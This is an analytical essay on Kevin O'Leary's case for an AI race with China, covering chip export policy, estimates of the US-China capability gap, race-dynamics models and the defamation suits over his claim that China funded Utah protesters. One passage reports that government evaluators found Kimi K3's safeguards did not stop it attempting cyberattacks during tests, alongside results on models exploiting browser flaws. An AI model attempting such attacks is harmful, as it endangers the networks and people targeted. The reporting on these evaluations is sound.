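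O'Leary is broadly right about the Cayman Islands structure, but the complaint that Chinese companies issue shares "without any guidance at all" is out of date. In December 2022 the American audit regulator said it had gained sufficient access to Chinese firms' audit papers for the first time, as Bloomberg's *US Speeds Up Timeline in China Firms Delisting Threat* reported. A statement by the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation cites official guidance that the agreement behind this access doesn't let China withhold or redact audit documents.

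O'Leary's testimony to Congress was about American savings going into Chinese companies. He didn't mention AI or data centers, and the testimony doesn't settle whether he would accept a Chinese investor in an American campus. He said that money invested in China ends up "propping up their military," so it is odd that he wants Chinese customers for American chips, the most important military technology.

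### The argument for selling chips to China

O'Leary opposed limits on Nvidia's and AMD's chip sales to China in July 2025, when the Trump administration was preparing to let the two companies resume sales of weaker chips. He did so again in December, when Trump approved sales of a much more powerful chip. The main argument for allowing sales is that they keep China dependent on American technology. If Chinese companies can buy from Nvidia, their engineers will keep writing software for Nvidia's chips, and Huawei will have fewer customers to pay for its next generation of chips. The United States also keeps the revenue and can still cut off supply later.

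Jensen Huang has made the argument for years. In October 2025, he complained that Nvidia had gone from 95 percent of China's market to nothing, and said he couldn't imagine any policymaker thinking that was a good idea (Fortune, 2025). CSIS's *Export Controls* similarly concludes that restrictions have pushed China to speed up its efforts to make its own chips. Trump has defended limited sales by arguing that they keep Beijing dependent, according to Davis's *Trump Backs Limited AI Chip Sales to China Despite Security Concerns* (2026), which summarizes a WIRED story.

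Amodei and other opponents of the sales reply that they give China the one thing it lacks for AI, which is chips. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei compared the sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." The comparison is exaggerated, since businesses mostly use these chips for ordinary work. But the opponents' underlying point fits the evidence on compute, because China has enough electricity to run almost any chip it can import.

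Huawei already has more demand at home than it can meet, which also counts against the dependence argument, at least for now. Imported chips hurt Huawei only if they take customers away from it. For the next year or two, most American chips sold to China would add to the country's compute without reducing Huawei's sales. The effect Huang describes could appear later, once Huawei can make enough chips to supply those customers itself.

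### From the H200 decision to the November halt

In December 2025 Trump approved the export of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. The H200 has the same computing speed as the H100 but more memory, and it is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which remain off-limits. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the chips are routed through the United States so that the government can collect a 25 percent tariff on them. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing such exports case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them.

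A House committee found that by May 11, 2026, the department had cleared 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon has identified as having ties to the Chinese military.

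The approved chips would have at least as much combined computing speed as all the chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026. At the end of 2025, China had computing capacity equal to roughly two million H100 chips, and the approved chips would add more than 40 percent to that if they all went there. They would need a little over one gigawatt of power, which China could easily supply.

Most of the Nvidia H200 chips meant for China never arrived, and much of the resistance came from Beijing. Early in 2026 the Chinese government reportedly approved the purchase of 400,000 H200s but told companies to buy only when necessary, and by April Nvidia had sold none, according to BGR's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Claims The Company Now Has 'Zero Percent'*. Ashraf's *White House AI Czar Sounds Alarm On Nvidia* reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, doubted that selling H200s to challenge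 Huawei would work.

Nvidia eventually sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25. At around $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips. About 600,000 more were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On November 17 Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping the chips to China and had no current plans to resume.

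Chinese companies also get American compute by buying smuggled chips and by renting chips in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power to Chinese firms, and US authorities are investigating whether it also diverted restricted Nvidia chips to China, according to *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026). Huang's resignation on November 12, amid allegations about a relationship with a Megaspeed executive, drew attention to the case. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly criticized the Commerce Department for being slow to restrict the company.

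On November 16 the administration announced a rule to restrict overseas data centers and counter smuggling, according to PBS News' *U.S. works to close loophole that let China access advanced AI chips* (2026). Until then, US rules had generally allowed Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad. Bessent said afterward that "the proper chip restrictions are in place." Huang's return as chief executive a week later hasn't reopened the Chinese market. The Star's *Jensen Huang’s return steadies Nvidia* (2026) reported that American restrictions and congressional investigations were continuing at the end of the month, while Chinese state media were calling for more self-reliance.

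### Do O'Leary's two positions fit together?

O'Leary's positions on Chinese technology and American chip sales fit together fairly well as trade policy. He told Congress, "I want to do business in China." He wants American companies to sell to China on fair terms and doesn't want Chinese companies to enjoy freedoms in the United States that Americans lack in China. An app that collects Americans' data is also different from a chip that leaves the country.

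But in the same testimony, O'Leary asked for American businesses to leave the Chinese market until the Communist Party makes significant reforms. Three months later, he argued against limits on chip sales to that market. Together, these positions would bar Americans from buying Alibaba's shares in New York while allowing Nvidia to sell Alibaba the chips to train its models.

The larger conflict is with O'Leary's own account of the AI race. In January 2025 he wrote that DeepSeek's progress would be "much more understandable" if it had obtained the best American chips. This makes sense only if such chips help Chinese companies build better AI. If the best AI wins wars, as O'Leary says, selling the chips to China is a serious military risk.

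O'Leary could answer that making China dependent on American chips is worth the risk. That would be true only if the sales slowed Huawei more than they sped up Chinese AI, and if Beijing let its companies become dependent. In 2026 Huawei was selling all it could make, and Beijing left hundreds of thousands of American chips in Hong Kong. Large sales would also make O'Leary's warning about electricity more accurate, because China's spare power is much more useful when it has American chips to run.

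## What winning would mean, and how the race is used against opponents

O'Leary says the country with the best AI will have the best economy and win its wars. The United States already has the best AI on broad measures of capability, but its lead over China is a matter of months. The last step of his argument therefore depends on how much economic or military advantage a lead of that size gives.

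### How far behind China is

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI found that by this measure every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. At the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154. The best Chinese models scored about 145, slightly below a model OpenAI had released that April.

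The US government's testing center found a similar gap in 2026. CAISI (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI borrowed its method from school exams. It treats each model as a student and each task as a question, then estimates ability and difficulty together from the pattern of right and wrong answers:

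odds of solving a task = e^(model's ability − task's difficulty)

On CAISI's scale, every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. If DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

In DeepSeek's own results, V4 matches American models that were only two months old. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. GPT-5.5 and V4 score almost the same on public mathematics competitions, but on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and V4 scored 44. Private tests deserve more weight because developers can tune a model to public ones, sometimes without meaning to.

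Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July, appears to be excellent at building web pages but well behind the best American models at breaking into computers. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models at front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see) on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models got through 28.5.

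Other 2026 estimates range from three to 12 months. The UK's AI Security Institute put open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, four to seven months behind, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In an August letter to the Commerce Department, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote that Chinese models were "potentially only 3-6 months behind." Kai-Fu Lee, a former president of Google China, said six to 12 months in November. About eight months is a reasonable middle estimate for late 2026, but these comparisons mostly cover released models, and developers in either country may have better unreleased ones.

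The eight-month lead is modest given that the United States has about seven times as much compute as China. Copying may be part of the reason. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of "distilling" an Anthropic model, which means training its own model on the Anthropic model's answers. If Chinese companies do this on a large scale, every American release also helps them, and building more American data centers would lengthen the lead by less than O'Leary expects.

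### Could eight months be decisive?

Some analysts think a short lead could be decisive. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an AI investment fund, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could give a country a military advantage like the one the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991. Amodei argued in his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek that because AI can help build better AI, a country that is temporarily ahead might turn its lead into a lasting one.

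Suppose AI eventually makes AI research five times as fast, and the United States reaches that point eight months before China. In those eight months, American developers would do as much research as would previously have taken them 40 months. China would still be eight months behind, but the gap in what the two countries' AI could do would be five times as large. On this view, building quickly makes sense even if today's lead looks small.

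The cyber tests give some indication of what such a difference could mean. UK AISI and CAISI asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The strongest American models used about 20 of the flaws to run code of their choosing, the most serious kind of break-in, while Kimi K3 could not do this with any of them.

But doing better in a test is not the same as winning. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND take the possibility of a sudden "wonder weapon" seriously. They also argue that an institution's ability to adopt a technology has mattered more than getting it first, with rare exceptions such as nuclear weapons. Even nuclear weapons gave the United States limited control. While it was the only country that had them, from 1945 to 1949, the Soviet Union tightened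 its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin.

O'Leary's reason, that war is "going robotically," doesn't favor the United States as clearly as he suggests. An army of robots needs factories as well as software, and Rogelberg (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, notes in *From the Trump administration to Kevin O’Leary, there’s a new narrative* that China installs more industrial robots than the United States. The argument that AI speeds up its own development supports O'Leary's conclusion much better.

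### Is the best model the right thing to count?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, would instead measure the contest by diffusion, the spread of AI into everyday work. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries pulled ahead in past industrial revolutions by spreading a general-purpose technology through the whole economy. Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook the other industrial powers because it had more engineers who could put new machinery to use in ordinary factories.

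Cheap open-weight models help with that. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability on five of seven tests. According to Axios, Kimi K3 ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in Arena's general text ranking while costing 40 percent less. For a factory or a hospital, a cheap, eight-month-old model may well be the better purchase.

Lee thinks this is close to how Chinese companies see things, telling Fortune that "Chinese companies are born to make money" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In Lee's account, they care more about building profitable businesses than about being first to artificial general intelligence, and they publish their models because they are competing with each other, not because the government orders them to. Lee accepts that export controls have pushed them to do more with less, but says they would be more frugal than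 American companies anyway.

Lee founded a Chinese AI company, 01.AI, and has reasons to present the industry as ordinary business. The same article reports that investors with government ties took part in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025, and that Xi Jinping has called for "independent, controllable" AI software and hardware. But state money doesn't prove that a company is trying to win a race to superintelligence, since governments fund many industries for economic growth.

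A good reply to the diffusion argument is that diffusion uses compute too. If every office and factory in a country uses AI all day, the country will need a great many chips and a lot of electricity to run the models. Lee also says the United States is "way ahead" on breakthroughs and that American companies have good reasons to spend more, such as attracting the best researchers and giving them enough compute for experiments. Ding has argued elsewhere that China is worse at spreading new technology than at inventing it, so measuring the race by diffusion may favor the United States anyway.

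Diffusion is therefore a reason to build data centers, but a weaker reason to build the very largest ones, because a company serving customers can spread the work over many smaller sites. O'Leary's campuses could serve either purpose. Their contribution to the economy would depend on whether businesses found good uses for the compute, which O'Leary rarely discusses.

### Does calling it a race make it more dangerous?

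Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little good evidence of a Chinese national effort to reach superintelligence first, and that American talk of a race could provoke one. Companies can also use such talk to resist regulation, and it makes agreements with China look naive.

A simple model shows how rivalry can make AI less safe. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built it in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In the two-team version, each side chooses how careful to be, from 0 (certain disaster if it wins) to 1 (no risk). Being careful slows a team down by the same amount. Each side also has a level of enmity, from 0 if it wouldn't mind the other winning to 1 if that would be as bad as a disaster. When both know how capable they are, the leader's choice comes out as:

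leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.4, safety rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50 percent. In both cases, if the leader were any more careful, the other team would do better by cutting its own safety and overtaking.

The percentages are only illustrations, but the formula is useful because it supports both sides. Ó hÉigeartaigh worries that race rhetoric raises enmity. Aschenbrenner and others want the United States well ahead partly because a bigger lead gives the leader more room to be careful. They could add that China may compete hard whether or not Americans call it a race, and that an agreement is worth little unless each side can verify the other's compliance.

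Those are serious replies, and a government could reasonably try to stay ahead while negotiating. O'Leary's version leaves little room for negotiation. If losing to China is the worst thing that can happen, almost any safety measure that causes delay looks like a mistake.

Some dangers also depend little on who is ahead. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks during their tests. An American lead wouldn't keep criminals from using an open-weight model with weak safeguards, but an agreement on what to publish might.

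### What a pause would cost

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's moratorium bill is the clearest test of the race argument in the United States. O'Leary argues that China would use any pause to overtake it.

If American compute had stopped growing at the end of 2025, China would have needed about 12 million more H100-equivalents to catch up, more than a dozen times what Huawei is expected to make in 2026. Even if Huawei's production grows as fast as Epoch AI optimistically projects, China would probably need until around 2030 to close the gap with chips from its own factories. It could catch up sooner by importing chips or renting them abroad, since a moratorium would leave Nvidia looking for customers outside the United States.

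A ban on new data centers would also leave existing ones running. American companies could replace old chips with better ones, and their researchers could keep improving algorithms. A one-year pause would probably shrink the American lead, but it seems unlikely to put China ahead.

O'Leary's claim about a long pause is better supported. The bill sets no end date, and Congress could take years to agree on the framework that would lift the moratorium. Maine's lawmakers, by contrast, passed an 18-month ban on data center development in April, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Shark Tank’s Kevin O’Leary wants to build a massive $100 billion data*. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it.

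### The claim that China pays the protesters

O'Leary also uses the race to explain why people oppose the Stratos Project. Speaking on Fox News in May 2026 about stopping American compute, he asked, "Which adversary would want that?" and answered, "There's only one: it's China." But a person can want the same outcome as a foreign government for different reasons. A rancher, for example, might oppose the project out of concern about water, without any direction from China.

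On April 27, two weeks before accusing opponents of working for China, O'Leary said on *Fox and Friends* that "most people don't like data centers for good reason," according to the complaint that Alliance for a Better Utah (2026) later filed in federal court. He cited higher electricity bills, which the Utah campus was supposed to avoid by generating its own power.

After the county vote on May 4, O'Leary claimed on social media that more than 90 percent of the protesters were paid and bused in, some of them from outside Utah. He offered no evidence, and Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that reporting by The Salt Lake Tribune disputes the claim. The June primaries, in which only Utah residents could vote, make it look even less likely. Two of the commissioners who had voted for the project lost, as did Stuart Adams, the state senate president, though other issues may have decided those races.

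O'Leary made the claim about Chinese money a week after the vote. On Fox Business' *Mornings with Maria* on May 11, he said a team of data scientists had found "two cells inside of Utah" working for the Chinese Communist Party. He identified them as Alliance for a Better Utah, a nonprofit, and Elevate Strategies, a consulting firm that works for Democratic candidates, and named people connected with them. In another appearance he said, "I'm not suggesting it. It's an irrefutable fact," Rogelberg reports.

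The evidence O'Leary described was thin. It included tens of thousands of social media comments from the same group of internet addresses, and tax filings that he said linked the Alliance to Neville Roy Singham, a left-wing activist in Shanghai. Shared internet addresses can suggest that one operator runs many accounts, but they don't show who paid a nonprofit in Salt Lake City. O'Leary also held up a chart on air that, according to the complaint, didn't mention China.

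Chinese interference in the wider debate is better documented. In June OpenAI said it had banned a group of probably Chinese accounts that used ChatGPT the previous winter to write posts against data centers. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm*, an NPR story, reports that the operators posed as Americans and complained about energy demand and electricity prices. OpenAI thinks a private Chinese company ran the accounts for provincial governments. The posts got little attention, and Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's threat investigations, said the debate "existed already." The operation also came before O'Leary unveiled the Utah project in late April, so it can hardly explain the opposition there.

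Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that "foreign-sourced dark money" was behind some of the local opposition. Representative Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, asked for a briefing on whether the government had evidence of Chinese influence. His request was reasonable, but it doesn't show that there was any such influence. The Bitcoin Policy Institute, which advocates for the cryptocurrency industry, published a report alleging a coordinated campaign but offered little direct proof.

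An Alliance employee said O'Leary had spoken of millions of dollars from the Communist Party, but NPR looked for the money and didn't find it. The group's tax documents showed revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade. Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR, "We haven't found much." He couldn't rule out secret payments to influencers, but said Chinese state media seemed much more interested in promoting China's own data centers.

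China would have little need to create opposition to AI data centers. In a Gallup poll published in May, about seven in ten Americans opposed having one built in their area. A majority of Republicans did too, although the administration they mostly support wants to build more.

### The defamation suits

On June 25, after receiving a legal demand, O'Leary posted on Instagram that he had "no evidence" that China or its Communist Party funded the two organizations or the three people he had named. Maria Bartiromo, the host of *Mornings with Maria*, apologized the next day.

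That didn't satisfy the people O'Leary had accused, and on July 15 the Alliance, Elevate Strategies and their founders, Joshua Kanter and Gabrielle Finlayson, sued O'Leary and Fox News Network for defamation in federal court in Utah. They allege that O'Leary repeated the accusations in at least ten media appearances, five of them on Fox within three weeks. They also allege that Fox never checked the claims with them and kept inviting O'Leary back after their denials. They are seeking compensation for lost business, emotional distress and damage to their reputations, as well as punitive damages.

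The plaintiffs also say O'Leary picked the wrong targets. Before May 11 the two organizations had published only a few posts about the project. Finlayson had appeared in one video about it, and Kanter had said nothing publicly.

O'Leary's lawyer, Jeff Neiman, called the suit a "cash grab" and said the plaintiffs had used O'Leary's comments to raise money (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Kevin O’Leary claimed opposition to his Utah data center was fueled by*). He also said the case would open the groups' funding to scrutiny. Fox said it had corrected the record on every program where O'Leary made the claims.

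In September both defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that O'Leary was stating an opinion (Huntsman, 2026, *Kevin O’Leary Seeks Dismissal Of Defamation Suit*). The defense also says that no "reasonable viewer" would have taken the claims as fact (Banta, 2026, *Kevin O’Leary argues no ‘reasonable viewer’ took his Chinese influence claims*). American law strongly protects opinions, and viewers may expect exaggeration from a television personality defending a business project. But the defense is awkward because O'Leary called the claims "irrefutable fact" and cited a team of data scientists.

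A second suit followed on October 14. Taylor Knuth, a former executive director of the Alliance, is suing both defendants over the same broadcasts, according to KSL's *Another Utahn sues Kevin O'Leary, Fox News over defamation claims*. Knuth left the Alliance on April 2, several weeks before O'Leary announced the Utah project, and says job leads disappeared after the accusations. Fox said it would fight the new suit. KSL's report the next day mentioned no ruling on the request to dismiss the first one.
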